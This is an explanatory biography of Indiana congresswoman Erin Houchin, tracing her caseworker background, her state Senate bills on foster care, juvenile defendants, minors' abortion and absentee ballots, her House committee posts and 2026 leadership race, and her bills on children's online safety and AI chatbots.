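# Erin Houchin: from child welfare work and the Indiana Senate to Congress and AI chatbot legislation

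## What did Erin Houchin do before Congress?

Erin Houchin, a Republican from Salem, Indiana, has represented the state's 9th congressional district, in southern Indiana, in the US House since January 2023. She previously served in the Indiana Senate, and before that she worked in child welfare and Republican party organising. In Congress, she has written bills on companies' obligations to minors who use AI chatbots.

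An AI chatbot is a program that uses artificial intelligence to converse in ordinary language, by text or speech. It composes each reply piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Many people use chatbots for homework or office work, and some use them for company. A companion chatbot is one that a firm designs to be a friend, partner or confidant, or that a user treats as one.

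A member of Congress introduces a bill. In the House, leaders send it to the committee that handles its subject, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, known as the floor. If the full chamber passes it, the other chamber repeats the process with its own committees and vote. Both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. Most bills never get out of committee, and a bill that has not completed the process by the end of a two-year Congress has to start over. Indiana's legislature, the General Assembly, works much the same way, with the governor in the president's place. A Senate Bill (SB) that both chambers pass becomes a Senate Enrolled Act (SEA).

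### Casework, consulting and party posts

Houchin has a bachelor's degree in psychology from Indiana University and a master's in political management from George Washington University. Her campaign biography, *About Erin Houchin*, traces her interest in politics to an internship at the Indiana Senate while she was a student.

Her first jobs, though, were with children. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that collects candidates' biographies, has the fullest set of dates. Houchin volunteered at New Hope Services, a social services organisation, in 2000, then worked from 2001 to 2002 for the Indiana Department of Child Services (DCS), the state agency that investigates child abuse and neglect and runs foster care. She spent the next two years as program director at the Community Alliance Promoting Education. She returned to DCS from 2004 to 2006, when she also worked as a trainer for Prevent Child Abuse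 Indiana.

At DCS, Houchin was a family case manager, the agency's title for a front-line caseworker. When someone reports that a parent has hurt or neglected a child, a case manager investigates and judges whether the child is safe at home. If DCS takes the matter to court, it becomes a "child in need of services" (CHINS) case. The case manager then recommends where the child should live, looks for relatives or foster parents to take the child in, and keeps the judge informed. Until 2019 the state's limit was 17 children per manager, and one manager sued DCS after her caseload reached 43, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *General Assembly passes DCS reforms*. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled against her in 2017, holding that judges could not enforce the limit because the statute did not spell out what DCS had to do to meet it.

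Going by Vote Smart's dates, Houchin did this work for about five years, roughly three of them at DCS. In 2023 she toured a child advocacy centre in Jeffersonville run by the nonprofit Family & Children's Place. The nonprofit wrote afterwards that she had spent the first half of her career in child services, which is generous given those dates (Family & Children's Place, 2023).

Houchin was active in the Republican Party both while she was a caseworker and after she left that job. She was vice-chairwoman of the Washington County Republican committee from 2005 to 2012. In 2008 she was a district co-director for John McCain's presidential campaign and a county coordinator for Governor Mitch Daniels. From 2009 to 2011 she chaired the state party's organisation in the 9th district, whose seat she later won. The governor also appointed her to the Indiana Commission for Women, where she served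 from 2010 to 2013. She earned her master's degree online during the years she spent at home with her children, Fehlinger (2022) reported from a campaign stop in *Meet Erin Houchin*.

From 2011 to 2014 she was southeast Indiana regional director for US Senator Dan Coats, dealing with residents, organisations and businesses on his behalf. She also founded a company, Contend Communications. Her official state biography, Indiana Senate Republicans' *State Senator Erin Houchin*, describes it as a communications, media relations and campaign consultancy with clients across the state. The campaign biography mentions only its work helping local law enforcement communicate with the public.

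### The 2014 election and the state Senate

In 2014 Houchin ran for Senate District 47, a rural southern Indiana district covering Crawford, Orange, Harrison, Perry and Washington counties and part of Dubois. She won the Republican primary with 54.5% of the vote, beating Tad Whitis, a Harrison County attorney. Whitis carried his home county by 1,934 votes to 802, according to WSLM's *Houchin gets GOP nod to run against Young in November* (2014), but Houchin won the rest of the district.

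In November she faced Richard Young, a Democrat who had once led his party in the Senate and, by her campaign's count, had held the seat for 26 years. Houchin won by 21,395 votes to 15,419, or 58.1% to 41.9%, according to Ballotpedia's *Erin Houchin*. She won again in 2018 with 66.5%.

Hers was one of three Senate seats that Republicans gained that night, increasing their majority to 40–10, according to WIBC's *Republicans Expand General Assembly Majorities, Sweep Statewide Offices* (2014). The party also had a supermajority in the state House. Democrats could not block Houchin's bills by themselves, so when one failed in later years, other Republicans had allowed it to fail.

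She served on the Commerce and Technology, Family and Children Services, and Utilities committees for most of her tenure. She also sat at times on Elections, Local Government, Tax and Fiscal Policy, Homeland Security and Transportation, and Veterans Affairs and the Military. From 2016 to 2018 she was assistant majority whip, helping to count and gather votes for her party. She also chaired the Indiana Commission for Improving the Status of Children. Her technology work mostly aimed to expand internet access. In 2015 she wrote a law creating grants for rural broadband, and in 2022, Fehlinger reported, she told her audience that the fight for rural broadband was what made her proudest from her Senate years.

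### Foster care: Senate Enrolled Act 1 (2019)

Senate Enrolled Act 1 of 2019 is the law that draws most directly on Houchin's casework. In 2017, Indiana had 20,904 children in foster care, more than any state except California, Texas and Florida, and its courts received 20,068 new child in need of services (CHINS) cases. Vanessa Summers, an Indianapolis Democrat, told the Indiana House that the opioid crisis had left the system with more children than it could take.

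An outside consultancy, the Child Welfare Policy and Practice Group, reviewed the Indiana Department of Child Services, and in the summer of 2018 a legislative study committee held four long hearings on its findings. According to a summary of the law by Fostering CHAMPS, a campaign on behalf of foster parents, the review dealt mainly with the early stages of a case. It covered prevention services, the legal definition of neglect, response times, caseloads and the difficulty of keeping front-line staff. The legislators also wanted to know why so many foster parents were quitting.

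This led to two companion laws. Republican Greg Steuerwald's House Enrolled Act 1006 lowered caseload limits and gave DCS 45 days instead of 30 to report on an allegation. Houchin's SEA 1 dealt with relatives, foster parents and the courts.

The act requires caseworkers to search diligently for all of a child's adult relatives when they recommend removing the child from the home, and to keep looking until the child has been in a placement for at least 12 months. They must describe the search in their reports to the judge. DCS must also give case managers a telephone contact they can reach at any hour for help finding a place for a child.

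SEA 1 gave foster parents a way to become parties to a CHINS case or a case to end the parents' legal rights. They ask the judge, who must agree if that would serve the child's best interests but can often decide without a hearing. The judge must hold a hearing for long-term foster parents in some situations, such as when they have filed to adopt the child. WFYI's *Senate Sends Foster Care Reform Bill To Governor* (2019) reported that "long-term" means at least 12 months. If a child returns to foster care, DCS must make a reasonable effort to place the child with the earlier foster family, where that suits the child.

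Under one provision, a parent who cannot afford food, clothing or shelter for a child, and who has not refused to seek help, is not neglectful for that reason alone. Another provision covers children who have spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care without anyone filing to end their parents' rights. A foster parent or relative who has had such a child for six months can notify the court, which must then schedule a hearing within 30 days.

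Earlier that session, Houchin had proposed a stronger measure, SB 389, which would have given foster parents legal standing, meaning a right to take part in the case, after six months with a child. She withdrew it before the committee voted and put the weaker right to ask into SEA 1. Two Indianapolis attorneys had lobbied for standing after the state returned their foster son to his mother. They told The Indiana Lawyer that they had not got it but were glad the conversation now included foster parents.

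She tied the law to her old job in the Indiana Senate Republicans' press release for the ceremonial signing, *Houchin’s child services bill signed into law* (2019): "As a former DCS caseworker, I understand the importance of providing efficient services". The law's contents fit that claim reasonably well, since the search for relatives and the round-the-clock telephone contact both concern what a case manager does on the day a child needs somewhere to sleep. But the act also had many other sources, including the outside review, the study committee and the foster families who testified.

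In January 2020 she followed it with SB 345, which would have created a legislative committee to oversee DCS. When she presented the bill, she cited the number of children who had recently died and the agency's funding, according to the state judiciary's bulletin, Indiana Courts' *Juvenile* (2020).

### Children as defendants: SB 279 and SB 449

Houchin took a harder line on children who commit serious crimes. In May 2018, a 13-year-old shot and wounded a classmate and a teacher at Noblesville West Middle School. Because both victims survived, the most serious charge available was attempted murder. Indiana did not allow children under 14 to be tried as adults on that charge, which Houchin called a loophole.

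Her first attempt to close it, SB 279 of 2019, would have let judges send children as young as 12 to adult court for attempted murder. The Senate passed the bill 45–3, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Bill in response to Noblesville school shooting stalls amid concerns*. Wendy McNamara, the Republican chair of the House criminal code committee, at first supported the bill but then blocked it. Legislators dropped the adult-court provision from the final text, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Bill to try 12-year-olds as adults for attempted murder fails*.

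She returned in 2020 with a broader bill, SB 449, which again covered attempted murder and added attempts at crimes such as kidnapping, rape and armed robbery to the charges that go straight to adult court. The Indiana Lawyer's *Late-night hearing approves adult penalties for youths* describes a committee session in which two juvenile court judges, then nearly 50 other people, spoke against it. Less than a year earlier, Houchin had thanked juvenile judges for their help on SEA 1. The two judges testified that young offenders can recover with treatment. Social workers and defence lawyers presented data showing that locked-up children reoffend more often, and several speakers, including the Democratic senator Greg Taylor, expected the bill to affect Black children and other minorities most.

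During the hearing, Houchin accepted 13 instead of 12 as the minimum age for adult court, offered to strengthen a ban on holding minors in adult prisons and agreed to a study of racial disparity. The committee passed the bill 4–2. One of the two opponents was a Republican, Susan Glick, who objected to voting on a text that staff were rewriting as the witnesses spoke.

Opponents continued to describe SB 449 as a bill to try 12-year-olds as adults, as Arthur (2020) did in *Child advocates align against bill treating youths as adults* after the Senate vote. But according to the official summary of the Senate-passed version, on LegiScan's *IN SB0449* (2020), 12 was the age from which a juvenile court could commit a child to the state's Department of Correction, for up to six years. That version still moved some attempt charges out of juvenile court, so the critics' broader complaint still applied.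 The Senate passed the bill 31–18, a much closer vote than the year before, and it died in a House committee.

### Minors and abortion: Senate Bill 404 (2017)

Her most contested law came earlier and concerned abortions for minors. Indiana already required a parent's written consent before a doctor could perform an abortion on a girl under 18 who was not legally independent. The exception was judicial bypass, a confidential court procedure that Supreme Court precedent then required. A judge could waive parental consent if the girl was mature enough to decide for herself or if an abortion was in her best interests.

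The version of Houchin's SB 404 that the Senate first passed would have required notice to at least one parent before the bypass hearing. "This is a bill about parental rights," Houchin said in the debate, arguing that the patients were children, not women. Vaneta Becker, a fellow Republican, answered that the bill would only "encourage back-alley abortions." The Senate passed it 36–13 on 28 February 2017, with four Republicans voting no, as WFYI's *Senate OKs Abortion Parental Notification Bill Despite Opposition* (2017) reported.

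The final version, which the Senate approved 31–10 in April, moved the notice to a later point. *Planned Parenthood of Indiana and Kentucky, Inc. v. Jerome M. Adams*, an appeal court opinion by Judge David Hamilton (Hamilton, 2019), describes how it worked. After a judge approved an abortion without parental consent, known as a bypass, the girl's attorney had to notify her parents by certified mail or in person before the abortion took place. The judge could waive the notice if that was in the girl's best interests, but no longer because she was mature. The parents of a 17-year-old could therefore still be told even if a judge had found her mature enough to decide alone. Judges had granted most bypasses to Planned Parenthood's patients because of their maturity.

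The act also required doctors to obtain a consenting parent's government identification and some evidence that the person was the parent, and to sign an affidavit about it. Anyone who knowingly helped a minor get an abortion without the required consent could be sued. Both sides in the later court case agreed that this "aid-or-assist" clause would stop Planned Parenthood from telling a minor about clinics in states with looser rules.

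In WFYI's *Parental Notification Abortion Bill Headed To Holcomb's Desk* (2017), Democratic senator Mark Stoops predicted that a court would overturn the law. Planned Parenthood, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union of Indiana, sued in May 2017. In June, federal judge Sarah Evans Barker blocked the new provisions before they took effect.

More than 96% of the minors who had abortions at Planned Parenthood's Indiana clinics had a parent's consent, and only about ten a year came through judicial bypass. The dispute was over how notifying parents would affect those few. Planned Parenthood filed statements from seven witnesses, who described girls afraid of beatings or of losing their homes, and one whose mother had found out and prevented the abortion. Indiana filed no evidence. Its lawyers argued that the state's interest was self-evident and that nobody could measure the law's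 effects until it was in force. In August 2019, Hamilton upheld the block on the law, writing for a 2–1 majority of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Indiana. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, he reasoned that notice would give parents a "practical veto" over a decision that the Constitution left to a mature minor.

That reasoning depended on a constitutional right to abortion. The Supreme Court sent the case back once, in 2020, and the Seventh Circuit reached the same result. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ended the right in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A month later, the Seventh Circuit's two-page order in *Planned Parenthood of Indiana and Kentucky, Inc. v. Kristina Box* (2022) lifted the block on parental notice, so Houchin's central provision could take effect, five years late. The Indiana Lawyer's *Injunction against ‘mature minors’ parental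 notice abortion law lifted* noted that the General Assembly was then in special session on a bill to ban most abortions. Such a ban would leave few abortions for the notice rule to cover.

The aid-or-assist clause fared differently because it was challenged on free speech grounds. In May 2024 Barker permanently barred the state from using it against Planned Parenthood for giving minors information (The Indiana Lawyer, *Federal court rules 2017 Indiana law restricting abortion information violates First Amendment*). State officials appealed, arguing that Planned Parenthood had to meet the consent rules for an abortion before it could tell a minor about lawful providers elsewhere. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit (2026) ruled against them. Barker's order also protects referrals and contact with out-of-state clinics on a minor's behalf, according to the ACLU of Indiana.

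### Absentee ballots: Senate Bill 353 (2021)

Houchin's last big fight in the Senate was over who could change election rules. In the spring of 2020, as the coronavirus spread, Governor Eric Holcomb and the state's bipartisan election commission moved the primary from May to June and let everyone vote by mail. Houchin argued that the state constitution gave only the legislature the power to make those changes.

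The Indiana Citizen followed SB 353 through several changes. The bill began in January 2021 as a requirement that people registering to vote prove their citizenship. A Senate committee replaced that with language barring the governor or the commission from changing election dates or expanding mail voting. The bill also came to require a driver's license number, or the last four digits of a Social Security number, on every absentee ballot application. The Senate passed it 34–15.

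Houchin defended the identification rule by arguing that in-person voters already had to show ID. She told the House committee about a constituent who had applied for a ballot and learned that someone else had already applied in the same name. She conceded to WIBC that such cases were rare, but said the state should tolerate none. An executive of the drug company Eli Lilly called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Election workers said many voters' files held only one of the two numbers, or neither, so an honest applicant could guess wrong and be rejected.

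The House committee, whose Republican chairman also sponsored the bill there, then cut nearly all of it. The remaining text required an identification number only for online applications. WFYI's *Major Changes Made To Controversial Absentee Ballot Application Bill* (2021) explained in a correction that under this version, officials could not reject an application if the number did not match the one on file. Houchin refused the changes and took the bill to a conference committee, where members of both chambers negotiate a common text. As a compromise, she proposed letting a panel of 16 senior legislators approve emergency changes close to an election. The chambers did not agree before the session ended, and LegiScan's *IN SB0353* (2021) lists the bill as dead. Houchin resigned from the Senate the following February to run for Congress.

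## How did Houchin reach the US House, and what posts has she held there?

Houchin first ran for Congress in 2016, less than two years after joining the state Senate, and lost. She won the same seat in 2022 and won a third term in November 2026.

### The 9th district and the 2016 primary

Indiana's 9th congressional district covers the south-central and southeastern parts of the state and has about 775,000 residents. Its largest city is Bloomington, home to Indiana University, and it includes the Indiana side of the Louisville metropolitan area.

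Democrats held the seat from 1965 to 2011, except for one two-year term. Republicans have won every election there since 2010, and Donald Trump carried the district 64% to 34% in 2024. The Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates elections, scores it R+15, meaning it votes about 15 percentage points more Republican than the country as a whole. The primary is usually a Republican's hardest contest in a district like that.

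The seat came open in 2016 because Todd Young, the Republican who held it, was running for the US Senate. Five Republicans entered the primary. Houchin's main rivals were Greg Zoeller, the state's attorney general, and Trey Hollingsworth, a businessman who had moved to Indiana from Tennessee the year before. Hollingsworth won with about 34% of the vote, followed by Houchin with 25% and Zoeller with 22%.

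News coverage of the race focused on Hollingsworth's money. He paid for much of his own campaign, and his father funded a super PAC that advertised for him. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with the candidate. His opponents attacked him as an outsider trying to buy the seat, but they also split the vote against him. About two-thirds of Republican primary voters chose someone else, and no single rival won enough of them. He then beat the Democrat, Shelli Yoder, 54% to 40%.

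### The 2022 race

Hollingsworth won two more terms, then announced on 12 January 2022 that he would not run again. Houchin entered the race the next day. On 29 January she said she would leave the state Senate to focus on the campaign, and she resigned on 4 February, about nine months before her term was due to end.

Nine Republicans ran in the May primary, and Houchin won with about 37% of the vote. Mike Sodrel received 26% and Stu Barnes-Israel, an Army veteran, received 21%. Sodrel had held the seat from 2005 to 2007, the only Republican term in the long Democratic run. Indiana holds no runoffs, so Houchin could win a crowded race without a majority, though a crowded field had worked against her in 2016.

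The general election was much easier. Houchin received 143,166 votes, or 63.6%, against 75,700 for Democrat Matthew Fyfe, and took office in January 2023.

### First-term committees

Republicans had just won a narrow House majority when Houchin began her first term. She received seats on the Financial Services, Education and the Workforce, and Rules committees, according to her office.

Most of the detailed work in the House happens in subcommittees. Houchin was named to five, according to her office's *Building on Success of Committee Assignments, Rep. Houchin Named to Five Subcommittees* (2023). Her three on Financial Services were Capital Markets, Housing and Insurance, and a panel on digital assets and financial technology. Of her two on Education and the Workforce, one covered higher education and the other covered health, employment, labour and pensions.

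The Rules Committee controls how the House handles other committees' bills, rather than covering a subject of its own as those two do. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the committee usually writes a resolution, called a rule, that sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The House votes on the rule before taking up the bill. If the committee does not act, most contested bills do not reach the floor.

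Because of that power, the majority party gives itself a lopsided share of the seats. Republicans have nine and Democrats four, according to the Clerk of the House's *Committee on Rules* page. Republican leaders can lose two of their members and still win 7–6, but a third defection would defeat them. Houchin had a seat on Rules as a freshman. These seats usually go to people the leadership expects to rely on, because the Speaker, who leads the majority party and presides over the House, nominates the party's members of Rules.

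She also co-chairs the Congressional Caucus on Foster Youth, which connects to her years as a caseworker, and belongs to the Kids Online Safety Caucus. Such caucuses are voluntary groups that promote a cause but cannot approve bills. Houchin also joined the Main Street Caucus, a group of Republicans who present themselves as pragmatic conservatives, but she has not always voted with her party's centre. In July 2023 she was one of 70 Republicans who supported an amendment to cut off military aid to Ukraine, while 149 Republicans and every Democrat who voted opposed it.

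### The move to Energy and Commerce

Houchin won re-election in 2024 with 64.5% of the vote to Democrat Tim Peck's 32.8%. That December, Republican leaders added her to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most House bills on technology, consumer protection, health care and energy. She gave up her seat on the Financial Services Committee.

Axios (2024) reported that she was one of ten new Republicans on the committee, three of them incoming freshmen. Freshmen rarely won seats there in the past, but the committee had recently had heavy turnover. Those ten now make up a third of its 30 Republicans.

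Houchin pointed to Indiana's economy to explain why she wanted the committee seat, telling The Republic that the state had "a diverse energy sector, a thriving manufacturing industry, and leadership in healthcare innovation" (*Houchin appointed to House energy and commerce committee*). WKKG's *Houchin to serve on Energy and Commerce committee* connected the appointment to her service on the state Senate's Utilities and Commerce and Technology committees.

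The move mattered for her later work on AI because Energy and Commerce oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces most federal consumer protection law. A bill on how companies must treat children who use their chatbots would normally go to this committee first. Houchin could have introduced the same bill while on Financial Services, but she would have had no vote when Energy and Commerce rewrote it.

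She also joined its Communications and Technology subcommittee, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Guthrie Announces 119th Energy and Commerce Republican Subcommittee Assignments*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) adopted a resolution that made the subcommittee responsible for broadband, broadcasting, streaming and "technology generally". Her new assignment therefore covered rural broadband, the cause Houchin had highlighted from her state Senate years.

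### Which committees she has held since 2025

The website of the Office of Rep. Erin Houchin lists four committees: Rules, Budget, Energy and Commerce, and Education and Workforce. The Education and Workforce listing is out of date. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 38* (2025) elected her to that committee again on 14 January 2025. But on 16 September, the *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States* (2025) from the Clerk of the House, the chamber's official record-keeper, showed only the other three beside her name. A later roster from the Clerk, *Committee on Education and Workforce*, does not include her either. She must have left the committee between January and September.

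Three committees is still more than usual. House rules limit a member to two standing (permanent) committees, but the House can waive the limit at a party's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. Both parties' own rules also generally limit members of the most powerful committees to a single assignment.

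Houchin got her seat on the Budget Committee through her seat on the Rules Committee. The Budget Committee draws some of its members from other committees, and its chairman introduced her in January 2025 as the Rules Committee's appointee (House Budget Committee, 2025). The Budget Committee drafts the House's annual budget resolution, a plan for total spending and revenue that does not itself become law.

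### Secretary of the House Republican Conference

All Republican members of the House belong to the House Republican Conference, which elects its leaders after each general election. In November 2024 Houchin ran for conference chair, the leader responsible for the party's message. The GW Hatchet reported that she dropped out the night before the vote and sought the lower post of secretary instead. She won, beating Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa. Lisa McClain of Michigan, the outgoing secretary, became chair.

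The conference secretary keeps the record of the conference's meetings and sits with the elected leadership, but the post carries no power over legislation. Houchin's office called her the second-highest-ranking woman among House Republicans in a release that a local broadcaster carried as *Congresswoman Erin Houchin Elected House Republican Conference Secretary* (2024).

As secretary of the House Republican Conference, Houchin has some influence over other members' careers because she has a vote on the Republican Steering Committee, which recommends committee assignments for House Republicans. According to the conference's list of the committee's members, the Speaker has four votes and the majority leader two. Houchin has one, as do the whip, the conference chair and the representatives Republicans choose by region.

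For the two years from January 2025, Houchin sat on both the committee that writes most technology bills and the committee that sets the terms for floor debate. She also had regular access to the leaders who decide what the House takes up, a combination few second-term members have had.

### The 2026 election and the race for chair

Houchin won again in November 2026 with 54.0% of the vote against Democrat Brad Meyer. This was more than ten points below her share two years earlier and her weakest general election result in the district. Republicans suffered sweeping losses nationwide and lost their House majority. Speaker Mike Johnson said he would step down as the party's House leader, as Grisales reported in *House Republicans to elect a new leader as they look to rebuild* (2026).

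On 10 November the Republicans who will serve in the next Congress met to choose their leaders by secret ballot. They picked Jim Jordan of Ohio, the Judiciary Committee chairman, over Steve Scalise of Louisiana, who had been Johnson's deputy, by 106 votes to 73 (Freking, 2026, *Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio elected to lead House Republicans*).

Houchin ran for conference chair, this time against McClain and Greg Steube of Florida. McClain received 93 votes, Houchin 57 and Steube 27, according to WJR's *Lisa McClain Wins Reelection as House Republican Conference Chair* (2026). McClain's total was four more than she needed for a majority of the 177 votes for the three candidates. Nearly a third of the conference backed Houchin, a respectable result against a sitting chair. But Mark Alford of Missouri will replace her as secretary in January 2027, leaving her without a leadership post or the Steering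 Committee vote that came with the job.

### What changes in January 2027

Her committee seats for the new Congress are less certain. The House elects committee members only after it convenes, but the parties often announce their choices earlier, as Republicans did for Energy and Commerce in December 2024. The party that loses the majority also loses seats on most committees.

Energy and Commerce has 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, according to the Clerk of the House's *Committee on Energy and Commerce* page, and Houchin ranks 22nd among the Republicans. If the parties swapped numbers, her rank would be just high enough to keep her seat, and departures by more senior members would make it safer. Her place on Rules would be less secure, because Republicans there would drop from nine seats to four and she ranks fifth. Jordan, as the new Republican leader, will nominate the party's members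 of that committee. If she loses her Rules seat, she will also lose the basis for her Budget seat.

Even if she keeps all three, she will have less control over what happens to her bills. The majority party chairs every committee, and the chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. The majority also runs the Rules Committee and sets the floor schedule. A member of the minority can still introduce bills, question witnesses, propose amendments in committee and vote, but cannot make a chair take up a bill.

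The usual way around this is to find a partner in the majority. A Democrat can co-sponsor Houchin's bill and press the chair for a hearing, or introduce the bill with Houchin as co-sponsor. Bills with wide support can also pass under suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The majority's leaders still choose which bills are considered this way.

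The one way to force a vote without those leaders is a discharge petition. If 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign it, they can bring a bill to the floor even if its committee and the Speaker object. Democrats did this while in the minority, with four Republican signatures, to get a vote on extending enhanced health insurance subsidies under the Affordable Care Act. The House passed that bill in January 2026, and Houchin voted against it. Petitions rarely succeed because members of the majority have to defy their own leaders to sign.

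Some of a representative's work depends much less on which party is in charge, and Houchin can still write letters in support of federal grants while in the minority. The day before the 2026 election, her office announced a $7.9 million federal grant for the Madison Railroad, in the southeast of her district. She had supported the grant with a letter to the Federal Railroad Administration.

Republicans control the House until the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of Houchin's bills that have not become law by then will have to start over under Democratic chairs. The same applies to the KIDS Act, the package of children's online safety bills that the House passed in June 2026.

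## How did Houchin come to work on children's online safety and AI?

Houchin was working on children's online safety by April 2024, eight months before Republican leaders put her on the Energy and Commerce Committee. She introduced her first bill on AI chatbots in September 2025, after most of a year on the committee. She traces her work on these issues to a social media account her daughter opened at 13.

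### From social media to chatbots

Houchin's earliest public statement on children and social media appears to date from 9 April 2024, when she and three colleagues introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in the House. The bill would require large technology companies to build in safeguards for users under 17. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, led the group, which also included two Democrats. The Senate was already considering a companion bill. None of the four mentioned AI in their joint announcement, distributed by PublicNow (2024), in which Houchin described herself as a mother of three who had seen technology's influence on children "both at home and in the classroom".

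Her interest therefore came before her move to Energy and Commerce, which she explained by pointing to Indiana's economy.

The new seat seems to have changed her role. In 2024 she had joined a bill that followed the Senate's, but on 15 September 2025 she introduced her own, the AWARE Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on minors' use of AI chatbots (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Warnings And Resources for Education Act*, 2025). In what appears to be her first public comment on chatbots, she said the bill would give families "practical guidance to navigate AI chatbot companions with confidence", according to Ripon Advance's *Houchin sponsors bipartisan AWARE Act to educate public on AI chatbots*. WIBC described it as the first House bill specifically about the risks companion chatbots pose to minors.

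Chatbots were also becoming a national issue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT, sued its maker, OpenAI. That December, Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, cited his death at a subcommittee hearing on children's safety bills, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript, *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online*. Houchin moved early, but any member following the news that autumn had a reason to act, regardless of their own family's experience.

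### The reasons she gives

The fullest account of what happened in Houchin's own family comes from two interviews. She told TIME that her daughter had joined a platform without her parents' knowledge, got around their parental controls and was messaging people she took to be young teenagers all over the world. When Houchin asked the company to delete the account, it replied that a 13-year-old could legally have one and that her parents had no authority over it (Alter, 2025, *Lawmakers Unveil New Bills to Curb Big Tech's Power and Profit*). In June 2026 Houchin identified the platform as Instagram, said her daughter had been staying up all night on her phone, and summed up the company's answer as "Pound sand. She's 13" (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Why is it so hard to persuade lawmakers to protect children online?*).

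The age of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Many social media companies avoid this requirement by barring younger children. COPPA does not require a company to close a teenager's account when a parent asks, though the company can choose to. In a November 2025 webcast, Houchin argued that the dangers are now well known and that Congress should not stick to a standard from the 1990s, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Panel Weighs New Guardrails for AI Chatbots* (2025).

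The episode with her daughter is the closest thing to a turning point in Houchin's public account. Alter reported that the helplessness Houchin felt led her to a bill on app stores and two bills on chatbots. The episode explains the app store bill better than the chatbot bills, because her daughter was talking to strangers on social media, not to a machine. But in both situations, a child can be deep into a conversation before the parents find out, and the parents may then be unable to make the company step in. Houchin gave no date for the episode in either interview and did not mention it when she introduced KOSA, so it may have come before or after her first bill.

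She also cites other families' experiences. In March 2026, after the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act, she said she had visited "parents who have lost their children to the harms of these platforms" (Rep. Erin Houchin's office, *Houchin Bills to Protect Children from AI Dangers Pass Energy & Commerce*, 2026). She did not name the parents or say when she had met them.

Bereaved parents have lobbied Congress on children's online safety for years, and several attended the December 2025 hearing. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, named five teenagers whose parents were in the room, and none of the five cases involved a chatbot. Two of the teenagers had died from fentanyl-laced drugs after contact with dealers on Snapchat or Facebook, two had killed themselves after cyberbullying, and one had tried a choking challenge he saw on YouTube.

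In the same March statement, Houchin said parents were "outmatched by new technology powered by Big Tech". Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, gave some support for this on the Broadband Breakfast panel. She said three in four teenagers use some form of AI companion, while only about 37% of parents know their teenagers use AI at all.

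Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank wary of technology regulation, was unconvinced. He told the panel that adults had panicked over video games and social media too, and that it was easy to tell a "mechanistic story" about why something is harmful. Fazlullah's figures show how common AI companions are, but they don't measure how much harm the companions do.

Houchin's years as a DCS caseworker play little part in these explanations. She cited them in a November 2025 statement listed on her office's *Media* page, but that statement was about the release of the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

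### Auchincloss, the caucus and Jonathan Haidt

Houchin's main partner on these issues is Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat and father of three who also sits on Energy and Commerce. He was the lead co-sponsor of the AWARE Act. The two led at least three of the bills at the committee's December 2025 hearing (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Legislative Hearing*). In September 2026 they introduced another, the 16 & Up Social Media Act, which would set a national age standard of 16 for social media (Rep. Erin Houchin's office, *Press Releases*).

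Auchincloss is the more combative of the two. He told TIME he was going for the social media companies' "jugular" with three bills. One would put a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion, and another would make platforms' legal immunity depend on their efforts against deepfake pornography and cyberstalking. Alter named Houchin as a co-sponsor of only the third, the Parents Over Platforms Act, under which a parent tells the app store a child's age and apps have to respect it. In *Families deserve a fair shot at protecting children online* (2026), Auchincloss described her as a fellow parent "fed up with the reckless arrogance of the social media corporations". They agree about parents' powers and a higher minimum age, but may disagree about taxes.

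The two also founded the Kids Online Safety Caucus, which Houchin announced in the week of 20 November 2025. They described it as a hub where lawmakers can work with parents, educators and industry experts. WIBC listed its aims as making technology companies more transparent, giving parents better resources, developing bipartisan policy that would survive a constitutional challenge, supporting research on young people's mental health, and watching for new dangers, especially from AI.

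The caucus's most visible work has been commentary by its two chairs. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube negligent in designing their apps for children. In *Joint Statement from Kids Online Safety Caucus Co-Chairs Houchin and Auchincloss* (2026), Houchin and Auchincloss welcomed the verdict but warned about "the limits of litigation". They expected the companies to rewrite their terms of service and keep invoking Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. They argued that Congress should raise "the age of Internet adulthood" to at least 16. When Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement that August, they again said it was no substitute for legislation (Houchin and Auchincloss, *House Kids Online Safety Caucus Co-chairs Statement*, 2026).

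Houchin and Auchincloss both have ties to the ideas of Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt's 2024 bestseller, *The Anxious Generation*, argues that smartphones and social media have damaged childhood and made teenagers more anxious and depressed. Auchincloss called his three bills the "UnAnxious Generation" package. Houchin's office said in March 2026 that she had "worked alongside" Haidt but didn't describe the work.

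Haidt recommends keeping children off social media until 16, the same age Houchin wants in law. Some other psychologists dispute the research behind his argument. They say the studies mostly find weak links between social media and mental illness and often do not establish which causes the other.

### What she would regulate and what she would leave to parents

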